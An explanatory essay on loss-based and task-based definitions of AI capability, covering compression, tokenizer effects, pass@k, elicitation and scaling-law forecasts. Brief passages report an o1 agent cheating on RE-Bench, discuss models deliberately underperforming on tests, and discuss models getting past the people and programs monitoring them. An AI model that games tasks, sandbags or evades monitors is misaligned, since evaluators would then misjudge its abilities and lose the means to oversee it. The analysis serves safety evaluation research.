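# Loss-based and task-based definitions of AI capability in safety evaluation

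## What is measured when an AI model is called capable?

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated research agents all run on such models. Before a company releases one, it usually wants to know about the model's capabilities, including whether it could help somebody build a biological weapon, break into a computer network or escape human control.

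Researchers define an AI model's capability in two ways. Under a loss-based definition, a model is more capable the better it predicts some specified text. Under a task-based definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds at specified tasks under specified conditions. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about whether a given model is dangerous and how fast the danger is growing, so a safety rule based on one may permit what a rule based on the other would prohibit.

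### From text to loss

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual length of a token at about four bytes, or four characters of plain English text. One family of models in the paper's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Given all the tokens so far, a model produces a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, software picks the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

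Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model starts with random parameters and processes an enormous body of text, predicting the next token at each position. The training software computes how poor each prediction was and adjusts the parameters to make the actual text slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Everything after that is post-training, which consists of further training on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning that rewards outputs people prefer or a checking program confirms. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives access to it, and the harness (the software around the model, with its tools and files) lets the model apply it. Published loss figures usually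 describe a base model, while task scores usually describe the post-trained model in a harness, so the two often measure different systems.

Raschka explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same at every position in the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average. In symbols, for a text of N tokens,

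L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t stands for all the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. The unit is the nat. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity, because perplexity is its exponential:

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 0.90 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 2.46, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about two and a half equally likely tokens. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 49,152 tokens has a perplexity of 49,152 and a loss of 10.8. Perplexity and loss always rank models in the same order when measured on the same tokens.

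Because loss is logarithmic, a model that gives probability zero to a token that does occur has infinite loss, whatever else it gets right. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, imagines a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. Nobody would build such a model by accident, but a developer subject to a rule about loss might have reasons to build a subtler version.

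### Why a better predictor is a better compressor

Loss can also be interpreted as the size of a compressed file. This interpretation goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and is the main reason people treat loss as a measure of intelligence.

Suppose a sender wants to encode a text in bits so that a receiver can recover it exactly. Short codewords are scarce. One bit distinguishes two messages and three bits distinguish eight, so a codeword of ℓ bits uses up a share 2^(−ℓ) of the whole supply. A sender who wants short files on average should give each message a share equal to its probability p, which makes its length −log₂ p bits. A message with probability 1/8 gets three bits. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the ideal length of the compressed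 text is

Σ −log₂ p(x_t | x_<t) = N × L / ln 2 bits

That is the model's total loss on the text, measured in bits instead of the nats used in the formula above. Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence* that arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of this length on long sequences. The receiver decodes the tokens by running the same model to get the same probabilities. So if one model has a lower total loss than another on a given text, it compresses that text into a smaller file, and vice versa. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, relies on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he describes pretraining as training a compressor, "or, equivalently, predictor", and proposes perplexity as a metric for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards.

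Greene tried this by compressing three texts with two ordinary compression programs, gzip and zstd, and with three sizes of the open model Qwen3. Each Qwen3 model's name gives its number of parameters in billions. Uncompressed text scores 8 bits per byte.

| Compressor | News articles from 2026 | Papal encyclical of May 2026 | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
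| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

Evaluators measure loss on held-out data, text that developers keep out of training, so that models cannot have memorised it. The news and the encyclical appeared about a year after Qwen3, so they meet this condition. Larger models have lower loss on every text, but loss varies more between texts than between models, so a loss figure means little unless the text is named. The largest model's loss, in bits per byte, is three times as high on James Joyce as on the news, and even the smallest model has a far lower loss on the news than the largest has on Joyce.

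One objection to calling this compression is that the receiver needs the model as well as the file, and the smallest Qwen3 takes up 600 megabytes. When Greene counted the weights, its score on one megabyte of news rose from 0.80 to 4,801 bits per byte. He estimates that the model would have to compress about 2.88 gigabytes of similar text before it beat zstd. Prequential coding avoids sending the weights. The sender and receiver start from the same random parameters and train identically on each batch after it is sent, so the total compressed size is the sum of the losses over training. But the size of the weights doesn't matter when judging a finished model, because an evaluator wants to know how well the model predicts, and the file size without the weights measures that.

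### Bits per byte, and a trap in comparing tokens

The loss L is an average per token, and different models cut the same text into different tokens. To compare them, evaluators divide the total loss by something that belongs to the text alone, usually its length in bytes. For a text of B bytes,

bits per byte = (N × L) / (B × ln 2)

Take a text of 100 bytes and two models with different tokenizers.

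| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 25 | 33 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity per token | 2.46 | 2.01 |
| Total loss (nats) | 22.5 | 23.1 |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.333 |

Model B has a much lower loss per token than Model A but compresses the text worse. It splits the text into more tokens, so each prediction covers less text and is easier on average. Wang and colleagues show an extreme case in models that predict single bytes. Many positions have almost no loss because the rest of a word is obvious once it has begun, and the large losses cluster near the boundaries between chunks. *zip2zip* (2025) corrects for this by taking the nth root of perplexity, where n is the number of bytes per token. This gives 1.252 for Model A and 1.260 for Model B, which ranks the models in the same order as bits per byte.

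When OpenAI published a chart of its models' loss in November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relayed a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the chart might not correct for the company's switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many papers describe it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* by comparing untrained models, which should all score the same if the tokenizer has no effect. An untrained model gives every token in a vocabulary of V the same probability, so its loss per token is ln V, and its bits per byte is that loss multiplied by the number of tokens per byte and divided by ln 2. A larger vocabulary increases the loss per token and reduces the number of tokens per byte, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web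 text the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, while the best size is 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Two tokenizers built by different methods, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differ by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text before any training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the bits per byte of the correct answer letter ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 depending on vocabulary size, while accuracy stayed at 22.95 percent.

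They also prove that no metric can at once give its best score only to the true distribution of the text, give identical predictions identical scores, and give all untrained models the same score. Bits per byte has the first two properties but not the third. I would not read the 0.88 as the size of the error in a comparison of two modern frontier models, whose predictions are very far from uniform. But it does mean that bits per byte measures a model together with its tokenizer, and that small gaps between different companies' models deserve suspicion.

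Changing the language also distorts the comparison. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that scripts such as Khmer typically need three bytes per character, where Latin script needs one. The same meaning therefore takes more bytes, and dividing the loss by the number of bytes gives a better score even if the model is no better at the language. The safest comparisons use the same tokenizer and the same text, which in practice means comparing successive models from one developer.

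### Tasks, scorers and repeated attempts

Task-based measurement requires a task and a scorer. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) treats a task as a set of instances, so adding two-digit numbers is a task and 23 + 34 is an instance. A scorer is the rule, program or person that decides whether an output counts as a success. It may compare the output with a known answer, run code against hidden tests, or ask an expert. Scorers can make mistakes. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite a 2023 case in which GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at coding between updates because the scorer mishandled a superficial change in how the model formatted its code.

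The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns that one failure is weak evidence about capability, because the wording may have been ambiguous, the scorer may have misread the answer, or the random choice of tokens may have gone badly. Because the output is sampled, a model can fail an instance and then solve it on the next try, so each instance has a success probability p. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) bases a definition of capability on p. If p is below some tiny bound, success is practically impossible. If p is above a chosen level, success is reliable and the ability counts as stable. If p is between the two, a success may be a lucky guess.

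Evaluators often allow several attempts. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts at a single instance,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5 percent, pass@1 is 5 percent, pass@10 is 40 percent and pass@100 is over 99 percent. Nobody observes p directly, so evaluators run n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count c successes, and compute the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

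estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 44.7 percent. Putting the raw success rate of 10 percent into the earlier formula would give 41.0 percent, which is too low on average. Averages across instances mislead as well. Take two instances, one hopeless and one with a 10 percent chance. Their average success rate is 5 percent, but their average pass@10 is 33 percent and not 40, because no number of attempts helps with the hopeless one.

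The same pass@k score can be alarming in one field and almost harmless in another, depending on how easily someone can test the attempts. An attacker with a hundred candidate exploits for a piece of software can run them all and keep the one that works, so pass@100 is close to the attacker's real chance of success. Someone with a hundred candidate laboratory protocols, only one of which works, would have far more trouble finding it because each takes weeks to try.

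### Elicitation, thresholds and tendencies

A success rate also depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which covers everything they do to bring out a model's best performance, including better prompts, worked examples, tools, repeated attempts, and extra training. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), an interview with the founder of the evaluation group METR, the host describes the approach as end to end. Testers take a model, try to fine-tune and prompt it, and then check whether it can do something like set up a new Bitcoin address on a new computer. Academic researchers more often study narrower questions, such as whether a model can reason in one particular way.

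A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. Policies have also used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, to decide when testing is due. When a threshold is defined by tasks, the policy also needs to specify the task instances, the scorer, the number of attempts and the elicitation effort. Otherwise, two honest teams can test the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

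None of these measures show what a model will do unprompted. CeSIA's *Evaluated Properties*, a chapter of a safety textbook from a French research centre, separates capabilities (what a model can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). A model may be able to write malicious code on request but never do so unprompted, and a coding test would miss the second fact. The two are hard to measure separately in practice. A model that gives more true answers than its predecessor may be more honest, or it may only have absorbed more facts. Propensities can also hide capabilities. CeSIA mentions a run of METR's RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, in which an agent using OpenAI's o1 cheated instead of solving the problem, so the run did not show whether it could have solved it.

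### The definitions, stated precisely

With these parts in hand, the two definitions split into four.

1. **General loss.** A model is more capable than another if it has fewer bits per byte on a broad collection of held-out text.
2. **Domain loss.** A model is more capable than another in a given domain if it has fewer bits per byte on held-out text from that domain.
3. **Observed success.** A model has a capability if its success rate S(B) on the task reaches a level τ, where B is the set of conditions under which the testers ran it.
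4. **Best-elicited success.** A model has a capability if the highest value of S(B), over all the conditions that the testers are able to try, reaches τ.

Using general loss assumes that one average can represent many kinds of text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) instead measures loss separately on 546 domains. OpenAI's recent figures are an example of domain loss, since they come from a fixed held-out set of the company's own code (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The choice of domain may matter less than one would expect. Ivanov computed loss for the base models behind 19 open models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all newer than the models. Results on the three mixes correlated strongly, though individual datasets did not always correlate as well.

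Both loss-based definitions rank models, but they do not establish whether a model can do a particular thing. Inferring from a model's loss that it can write a working exploit requires a further claim about which abilities appear at which loss. Some researchers even define emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in larger models, by the loss at which they appear. Task-based definitions establish whether a model has a named ability, but they cover only the abilities that someone thought to test. A capability index, which is one number fitted to scores on many benchmarks, restores some generality.

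A model's observed success rate can be far below the best rate that elicitation can produce. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if only further training would produce it. Suppose a model succeeds 90 percent of the time with one prompt in twenty and never with the other nineteen. Its average success rate is 4.5 percent, and its best is 90 percent. Someone choosing a customer-service bot should care about the average, since customers will not find the prompt that works, while someone worried about a determined attacker should care about the best rate.

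Under the fourth definition, the highest success rate testers find is a lower bound on the highest achievable rate, because adding another technique can raise the figure but never reduce it. CeSIA nevertheless describes tests for dangerous capabilities as giving upper bounds on risk, which is why testers push elicitation as far as they can. The figure can serve as an upper bound only on the assumption that nobody else will do much better than the testers did.

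### When does a failure show that a model can't?

Researchers faced this problem years before safety policies depended on it. In a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, gave a working definition that she took from OpenAI's paper on its coding model Codex. A model counts as capable of a task X if it has the capacity, "possibly latent", to perform X. She gave two sufficient conditions. The first is that people can get the model to do X by prompting, by fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or by some other method that draws on abilities the model already has. The second is that the model can do some task Y, and we know that doing Y requires doing X.

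She wanted to define misalignment. If a model writes buggy code, that might be incompetence. If it could have written working code and could tell that the user wanted it, the problem is something other than incompetence. Distinguishing the two cases depends on how capability is defined.

Commenters asked how much fine-tuning can be used to reveal an ability before it starts teaching it, and one participant admitted to having no precise criterion. The indirect condition drew a stronger objection. A critic argued that an outside observer can't establish that Y requires X, only that Y requires information from which X follows, and a model might hold that information without being able to separate X out. A defender of the condition conceded that some assumptions about the model's internals are unavoidable, but added that a model might be able to use knowledge in its plans even if no prompting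 or fine-tuning could get it to state that knowledge, much as people act on things they can't put into words. I think this is the important point for safety, because elicitation would miss such knowledge.

Harding and Sharadin offer the most careful account so far. They begin with the definition they think practitioners already use, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions (prompt, tokenizer, sampling method and so on). Requiring reliability rules out flukes, since a program that emits random tokens will eventually produce any answer. Because the conditions can vary, a model that performs badly on a bad prompt can still count as capable, just as an expert on Ming vases does not lose the skill when the light is poor.

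This does not account for answers that are correct by coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever it is asked will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. In a real case, a 2019 study found that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its high score on tests of logical inference to crude cues such as word overlap between premise and conclusion, and that it did worse on examples where those cues suggested the wrong answer. Later work found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects.

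Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition, saying that a model can do X if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X. As shorthand, they say that the model succeeds when it "tries". An interviewee in Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing* remarks that language models "aren't really trying to show or not show capabilities", because they predict text, perhaps in the character of an assistant. Harding and Sharadin use "tries" in a weaker sense that avoids this objection, and they give a behavioural test for it. An output counts as an attempt at X if it changes when the tester changes something relevant to X and stays the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. For example, an attempt at addition should give a new answer when 23 is replaced with 24, but not when "+" is replaced with "plus".

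In the resulting procedure, evaluators first define success, choose a test for what counts as an attempt, and generate many questions. They then run the model on the questions under several sets of conditions and discard every output that fails the attempt test. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs under any one set of conditions, it has the ability; otherwise it lacks it.

Discarding refusals matters in safety testing because a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still be able to explain it. Scoring the refusal as a failure would count unwillingness as inability. On this account, training a model to refuse mostly changes how often it tries, not how well it performs when it does. That fits the evidence that clever prompts and a little fine-tuning undo such training. Similarly, a content filter on the outputs removes an ability from the deployed product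 but not from the model, so anyone who steals the weights would still have it.

The account has problems, some of which Harding and Sharadin point out. If training ensured that no prompt could get a model to try to produce hate speech, we would want to say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. This is a standard counterexample to conditional theories of human ability, and Harding and Sharadin suggest considering only actions the model has some real probability of taking. They also warn against confident claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions, since discarding most of the data leaves little evidence.

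I think a model that always answers addition problems with the correct sum plus one is a worse case for the behavioural test. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the phrasing changes, so it passes the test despite getting every question wrong. An evaluator following the protocol would record that the model sincerely tried but cannot add. However, a model that was deliberately underperforming could give the same answers. Harding and Sharadin do not claim that their test is the only one, and they expect some cases to require looking at the model's internal computation.

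They are more definite about fine-tuning than the forum thread was. A fine-tuned model is strictly a new model, but if fine-tuning brings out an ability with very little computing power, that is indirect evidence that the original model had it. They suggest that the amount of computing power needed might measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

### The argument from weakness

Safety decisions need a definition of capability mainly because companies have argued that a model must be safe to release if it can't do dangerous things. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how they justified releases this way for a couple of years. Lawrence Chan of METR told the publication that the labs implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to make this case. For example, a model that fails a biology quiz is not going to help anybody make a bioweapon.

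The middle step, that the model can't, is a claim about capability, and the definitions differ on what would establish it. Low observed success shows only that the model failed under the conditions the testers used. Low best-elicited success is stronger evidence, but it is a claim about all possible conditions, and testers can try only some of them. No finite number of failed prompts quite proves that the model lacks an ability, because a single working prompt would prove that it has it. A high loss could in principle support the claim without any list of prompts, but only given good evidence that the dangerous ability never appears at that loss.

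For weak models these differences hardly mattered, because the models failed by every measure. But models improved quickly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard for AI, came out in 2023, and models matched human performance on it within a year. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on a two-month-old benchmark for correcting errors in laboratory instructions, on which human experts with internet access score about 79 percent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI systems, told Transformer he expected arguments from inability to fail within a year. Chan expected companies to argue instead that a model can't do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard". That argument also needs a definition of capability, since it depends on whether the model can get past the people and programs watching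 it.

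## How well does loss predict success on tasks?

A developer who argues that a model can't do something dangerous because its loss is high needs evidence that loss predicts success on tasks. Much of the research on this began because training a large model is expensive, and developers want to know what a run will produce before they pay for it. They have become fairly good at forecasting loss, but forecasting what the model will be able to do has been harder.

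### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in the input changes the output by the same factor. With P for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens,

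L ∝ P^(−0.076) and L ∝ D^(−0.095)

where each law applies as long as the other quantity is not the bottleneck. These exponents, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) quotes, mean that ten times as many parameters cut the loss by 16 percent and ten times as much text cuts it by 20 percent.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put both quantities into one formula and added a floor:

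L(P, D) = E + a/P^α + b/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. Training takes about C = 6PD operations. If C is split optimally between parameters and data, the two extra-loss terms stay in a constant ratio as C grows, and the avoidable loss, L − E, falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

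These laws are easy to get wrong. Kaplan's team concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data, while Hoffmann's team concluded that both should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *Small-Scale Experiments* that Kaplan's advice led developers to train early language models on too little text. In their own experiments with small models, Lourie's team could not see any law when they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each scale, but they got an accurate one with 256. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) adds that forecasts from Hoffmann's formula get worse as the gap in compute widens between the models used to fit the formula and the model being predicted.

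A careful developer can forecast a large model's loss from much smaller models. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to models that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on held-out internal code, and the prediction was highly accurate.

### Loss and scores across 31 models

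The most cited evidence that loss tracks ability comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They tested 31 public models from many organisations, with different tokenizers, training data and architectures, on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. For each area they also collected about 100 million characters of recent text, using web pages for knowledge, Python projects for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematics. They then compared each model's average benchmark score with its loss on the text, in bits per character.

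The relationship was close to a straight line. The Pearson correlation, which is −1 when points lie exactly on a falling line and 0 when there is no linear trend, was −0.93 overall and around −0.95 within each area. On single benchmarks, it was −0.95 for the trivia test TriviaQA, −0.89 for MMLU and −0.88 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to an everyday scene. Scores were about 3 points from the line on average.

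Loss can't reliably rank models whose scores are only a few points apart. If each model's score is typically 3.1 points off the line, the predicted difference between two models is typically off by 4.4 points. The correlation looks so strong partly because the models ranged from weak to strong.

The text used to measure loss also has to match the task. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. For a test in which models solve mathematics problems by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone. These results support measuring loss by domain rather than on general text. That is difficult in safety testing, because an evaluator has to guess which text draws on a dangerous ability.

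Some models scored better than their loss predicted. The Qwen models did far better than predicted in mathematics, but Huang and colleagues found signs that the models' training data had included benchmark questions and left them out of the fit. Loss on fresh text was probably the better guide to these models' capability, since their benchmark scores were inflated. DeepSeek's coding models also scored better than predicted, and the researchers suspected that the training data resembled the tests but could not confirm it.

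The study covers only base models, inputs of fewer than 2,000 tokens, and models already good enough to get meaningful scores. Huang and colleagues warn that the linear relationship may not hold for models in which an ability has yet to appear, which is the case safety evaluators care about most.

### GPT-4's coding forecast

Huang and colleagues measured loss and scores on finished models, which is easier than predicting the scores of a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer checks by running the code. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate in smaller models and extrapolated it across a thousandfold gap in compute.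 OpenAI says it could reliably predict this aspect of GPT-4's performance.

This forecast predicted pass rates directly from compute, without using loss, so it shows that some task results are predictable but not that loss predicts them. The method also requires small models that occasionally succeed, because it uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is minus infinity when the pass rate is zero. Although the average across problems changed smoothly as models grew, success on some individual problems fell and then rose, or rose and then fell. A forecast of average coding ability can therefore be accurate without being much help in predicting whether a model will write a particular program correctly.

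### Forecasting accuracy in two steps

A more common method predicts a model's loss first, then uses that loss to predict its task scores. Meta used it to forecast Llama 3's scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Bhagia, Liu and colleagues extended it to eight multiple-choice tests and published the details in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024).

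They first trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on varying amounts of text. For each test question, they computed each model's loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte. One HellaSwag question describes a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and the correct ending is that she "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". For this question, the task loss is the model's loss on those words, given the description.

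The first step of the forecast fits Hoffmann's formula to these task losses and uses it to predict the task loss of a larger model. The second step converts loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = g + h / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the accuracy from guessing, g + h is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is. As loss falls, the model goes from guessing to getting nearly everything right. Bhagia and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each test, using about 1,400 measurements taken at various points in the small models' training.

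They then predicted the scores of two much larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the ladder took about 1 percent as much compute as training those two models combined. On four of the eight tests, the predictions for both models were within 2 points of the true accuracy, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points.

An invented example shows where the method is fragile. Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 percent, and task loss has a floor of 0.40 bits per byte. The part of the loss above the floor is 0.80 at 10^19 operations and shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. Curve A has k = 12 and L₀ = 0.8, and curve B has k = 8 and L₀ = 0.7.

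| Training compute | Task loss | Accuracy on curve A | Accuracy on curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.20 | 26% | 26% |
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 31% | 31% |
| 10^21 | 0.85 | 52% | 42% |
| 10^22 | 0.74 | 76% | 57% |
| 10^23 | 0.65 | 89% | 69% |

A developer with only the two smallest models could not tell the curves apart, yet they differ by 20 points at 10^23. The loss forecast is perfect in this example, so all the disagreement comes from the second step. If the developer instead overestimates the loss at 10^22 by 5 percent in the first step, the forecast on curve A drops from 76 to 68 percent. Bhagia and colleagues had errors of about that size, averaging 5.2 percent of the task loss for the smaller target model and 6.6 percent for the larger.

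Some of their errors were much bigger. They overestimated the 7-billion-parameter model's loss on ARC-Challenge by 7 percent, and their final forecast of its accuracy was off by 17 percent of the true value. Using loss on ordinary web text instead of loss on the correct answers reduced that error to 1.4 percent. But on MMLU, with the larger model, the same substitution increased the error from 0.7 to 5 percent. The researchers consider loss on the task's own answers the better default, because web text may have little in common with a new kind of task.

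How well loss predicts success also depends on the format of the question. In these experiments, the evaluators computed the model's loss on each possible answer separately and counted the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. When the prompt instead lists the options and the model has to pick a letter, models show no ability until they have several billion parameters. The small ladder models therefore give a useful trend for the first format but very little for the second, even though the questions are the same.

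### How many tasks scale predictably?

Studies that report successful forecasts may have picked tasks that are easy to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) classified how scores changed as loss fell on all 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and closely followed a simple formula on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

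Loss may still be useful on the other 61 percent, because the count includes sudden rises as failures, and an S-shaped curve can describe a sudden rise once some of the models have reached it. Researchers disagree about what causes these rises. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) attribute many of them to the choice of metric, while Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) tie them to thresholds in loss. Some of the other irregular results may come from how the experiments were set up. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models' losses were too close together, while another group found a trend in models with a wider range of losses. On CommonsenseQA, one study found a clean trend, while another that offered fewer answer options found a rise and then a fall.

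The choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between models, which is a more serious problem for any rule based on loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho took models trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two collections of web text, and tested them on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. The RedPajama models did better than the C4 models at a given loss on C4 but worse at a given loss on code in 100 programming languages, even though the models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons.

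Holding the training data constant seems to remove much of this problem. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same training data and equal loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This is compatible with the count of 46 tasks, because loss can determine a score even when nobody knows in advance what the curve looks like. A developer who has tested one model at a given loss can therefore say a good deal about another model with the same loss and training data, but much less about a model whose loss is lower than any tested so far.

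### Probability on the wrong answers

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains one reason that loss can fail to predict success on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4, so its loss on that option is 0.92 nats. The model chooses correctly if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them has 0.5. The loss on the correct option is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the model chose correctly.

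Researchers tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and tracked how each question's score changed with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the available options, only about 40 percent of the questions still had such a strong correlation. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

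Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations need not cancel out, even over a large test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is competing with the right answer. They suggest also forecasting the probability of every wrong option, but the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for any given probability on the right answer.

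Bhagia and colleagues tried a similar approach, replacing the loss on the correct answer with a measure that also took the wrong answers into account, and the forecasts for several tests got worse. On MMLU, the error rose from about 1 percent to about 20 percent. With their original measure, the points from all the small models lay close to a single curve, so the effect of wrong answers on the average score may be fairly stable within one training recipe. A forecast of the average could then succeed even when forecasts for individual questions fail. That is good enough for an exam, but it may not be for a test in which only a handful of questions concern the dangerous steps.

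### Equal loss, unequal results

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, deliberately built models with nearly the same loss but different abilities. They used artificial languages with known rules, so they could compute the lowest possible loss and train models until they almost reached it. The models filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The researchers measured ability by testing whether a simple classifier, trained on each model's internal representations, could recover facts about sentence structure.

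Models with nearly the same loss can differ in how well they perform tasks. In one study, two models had the same architecture, but one was trained with an extra objective meant to spoil its performance on later tasks. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.204 and scored 89.9 percent on one task and 49.2 percent on another. The spoiled model had a loss of 3.206 and scored 83.1 and 42.3 percent. The researchers also tested the true probabilities in place of a model's representations. These have the lowest possible loss, 3.196, but gave only 71.2 and 39.7 percent on the same two tasks. Larger models also scored 2 to 7 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

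The result is limited evidence against loss as a predictor. Loss depends on the probabilities a model outputs, and two models that gave identical probabilities to every possible text would answer every prompt identically. Liu and colleagues found the gaps by training something new on top of the models' internal representations, so the experiment is most relevant to fine-tuning and other post-training, where two models with the same loss may reach different levels of performance. Real language models are also still far from the lowest possible loss. But the spoiled model shows that a developer can change what a model is good for while barely changing its loss, which matters if a safety rule gives developers a reason to do so.

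### Skipping the loss

If the second step of the forecast adds so much error, a developer could leave it out. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and forecast accuracy directly from compute. With Q for accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and constants A and α fitted to each benchmark, they used

−ln Q = A / C^α

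for models trained with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Averaged over their benchmarks, the direct forecast missed by 1.5 points. Two versions of the two-step method, tested on the same experiments, missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss that grow when the second curve turns them into accuracy.

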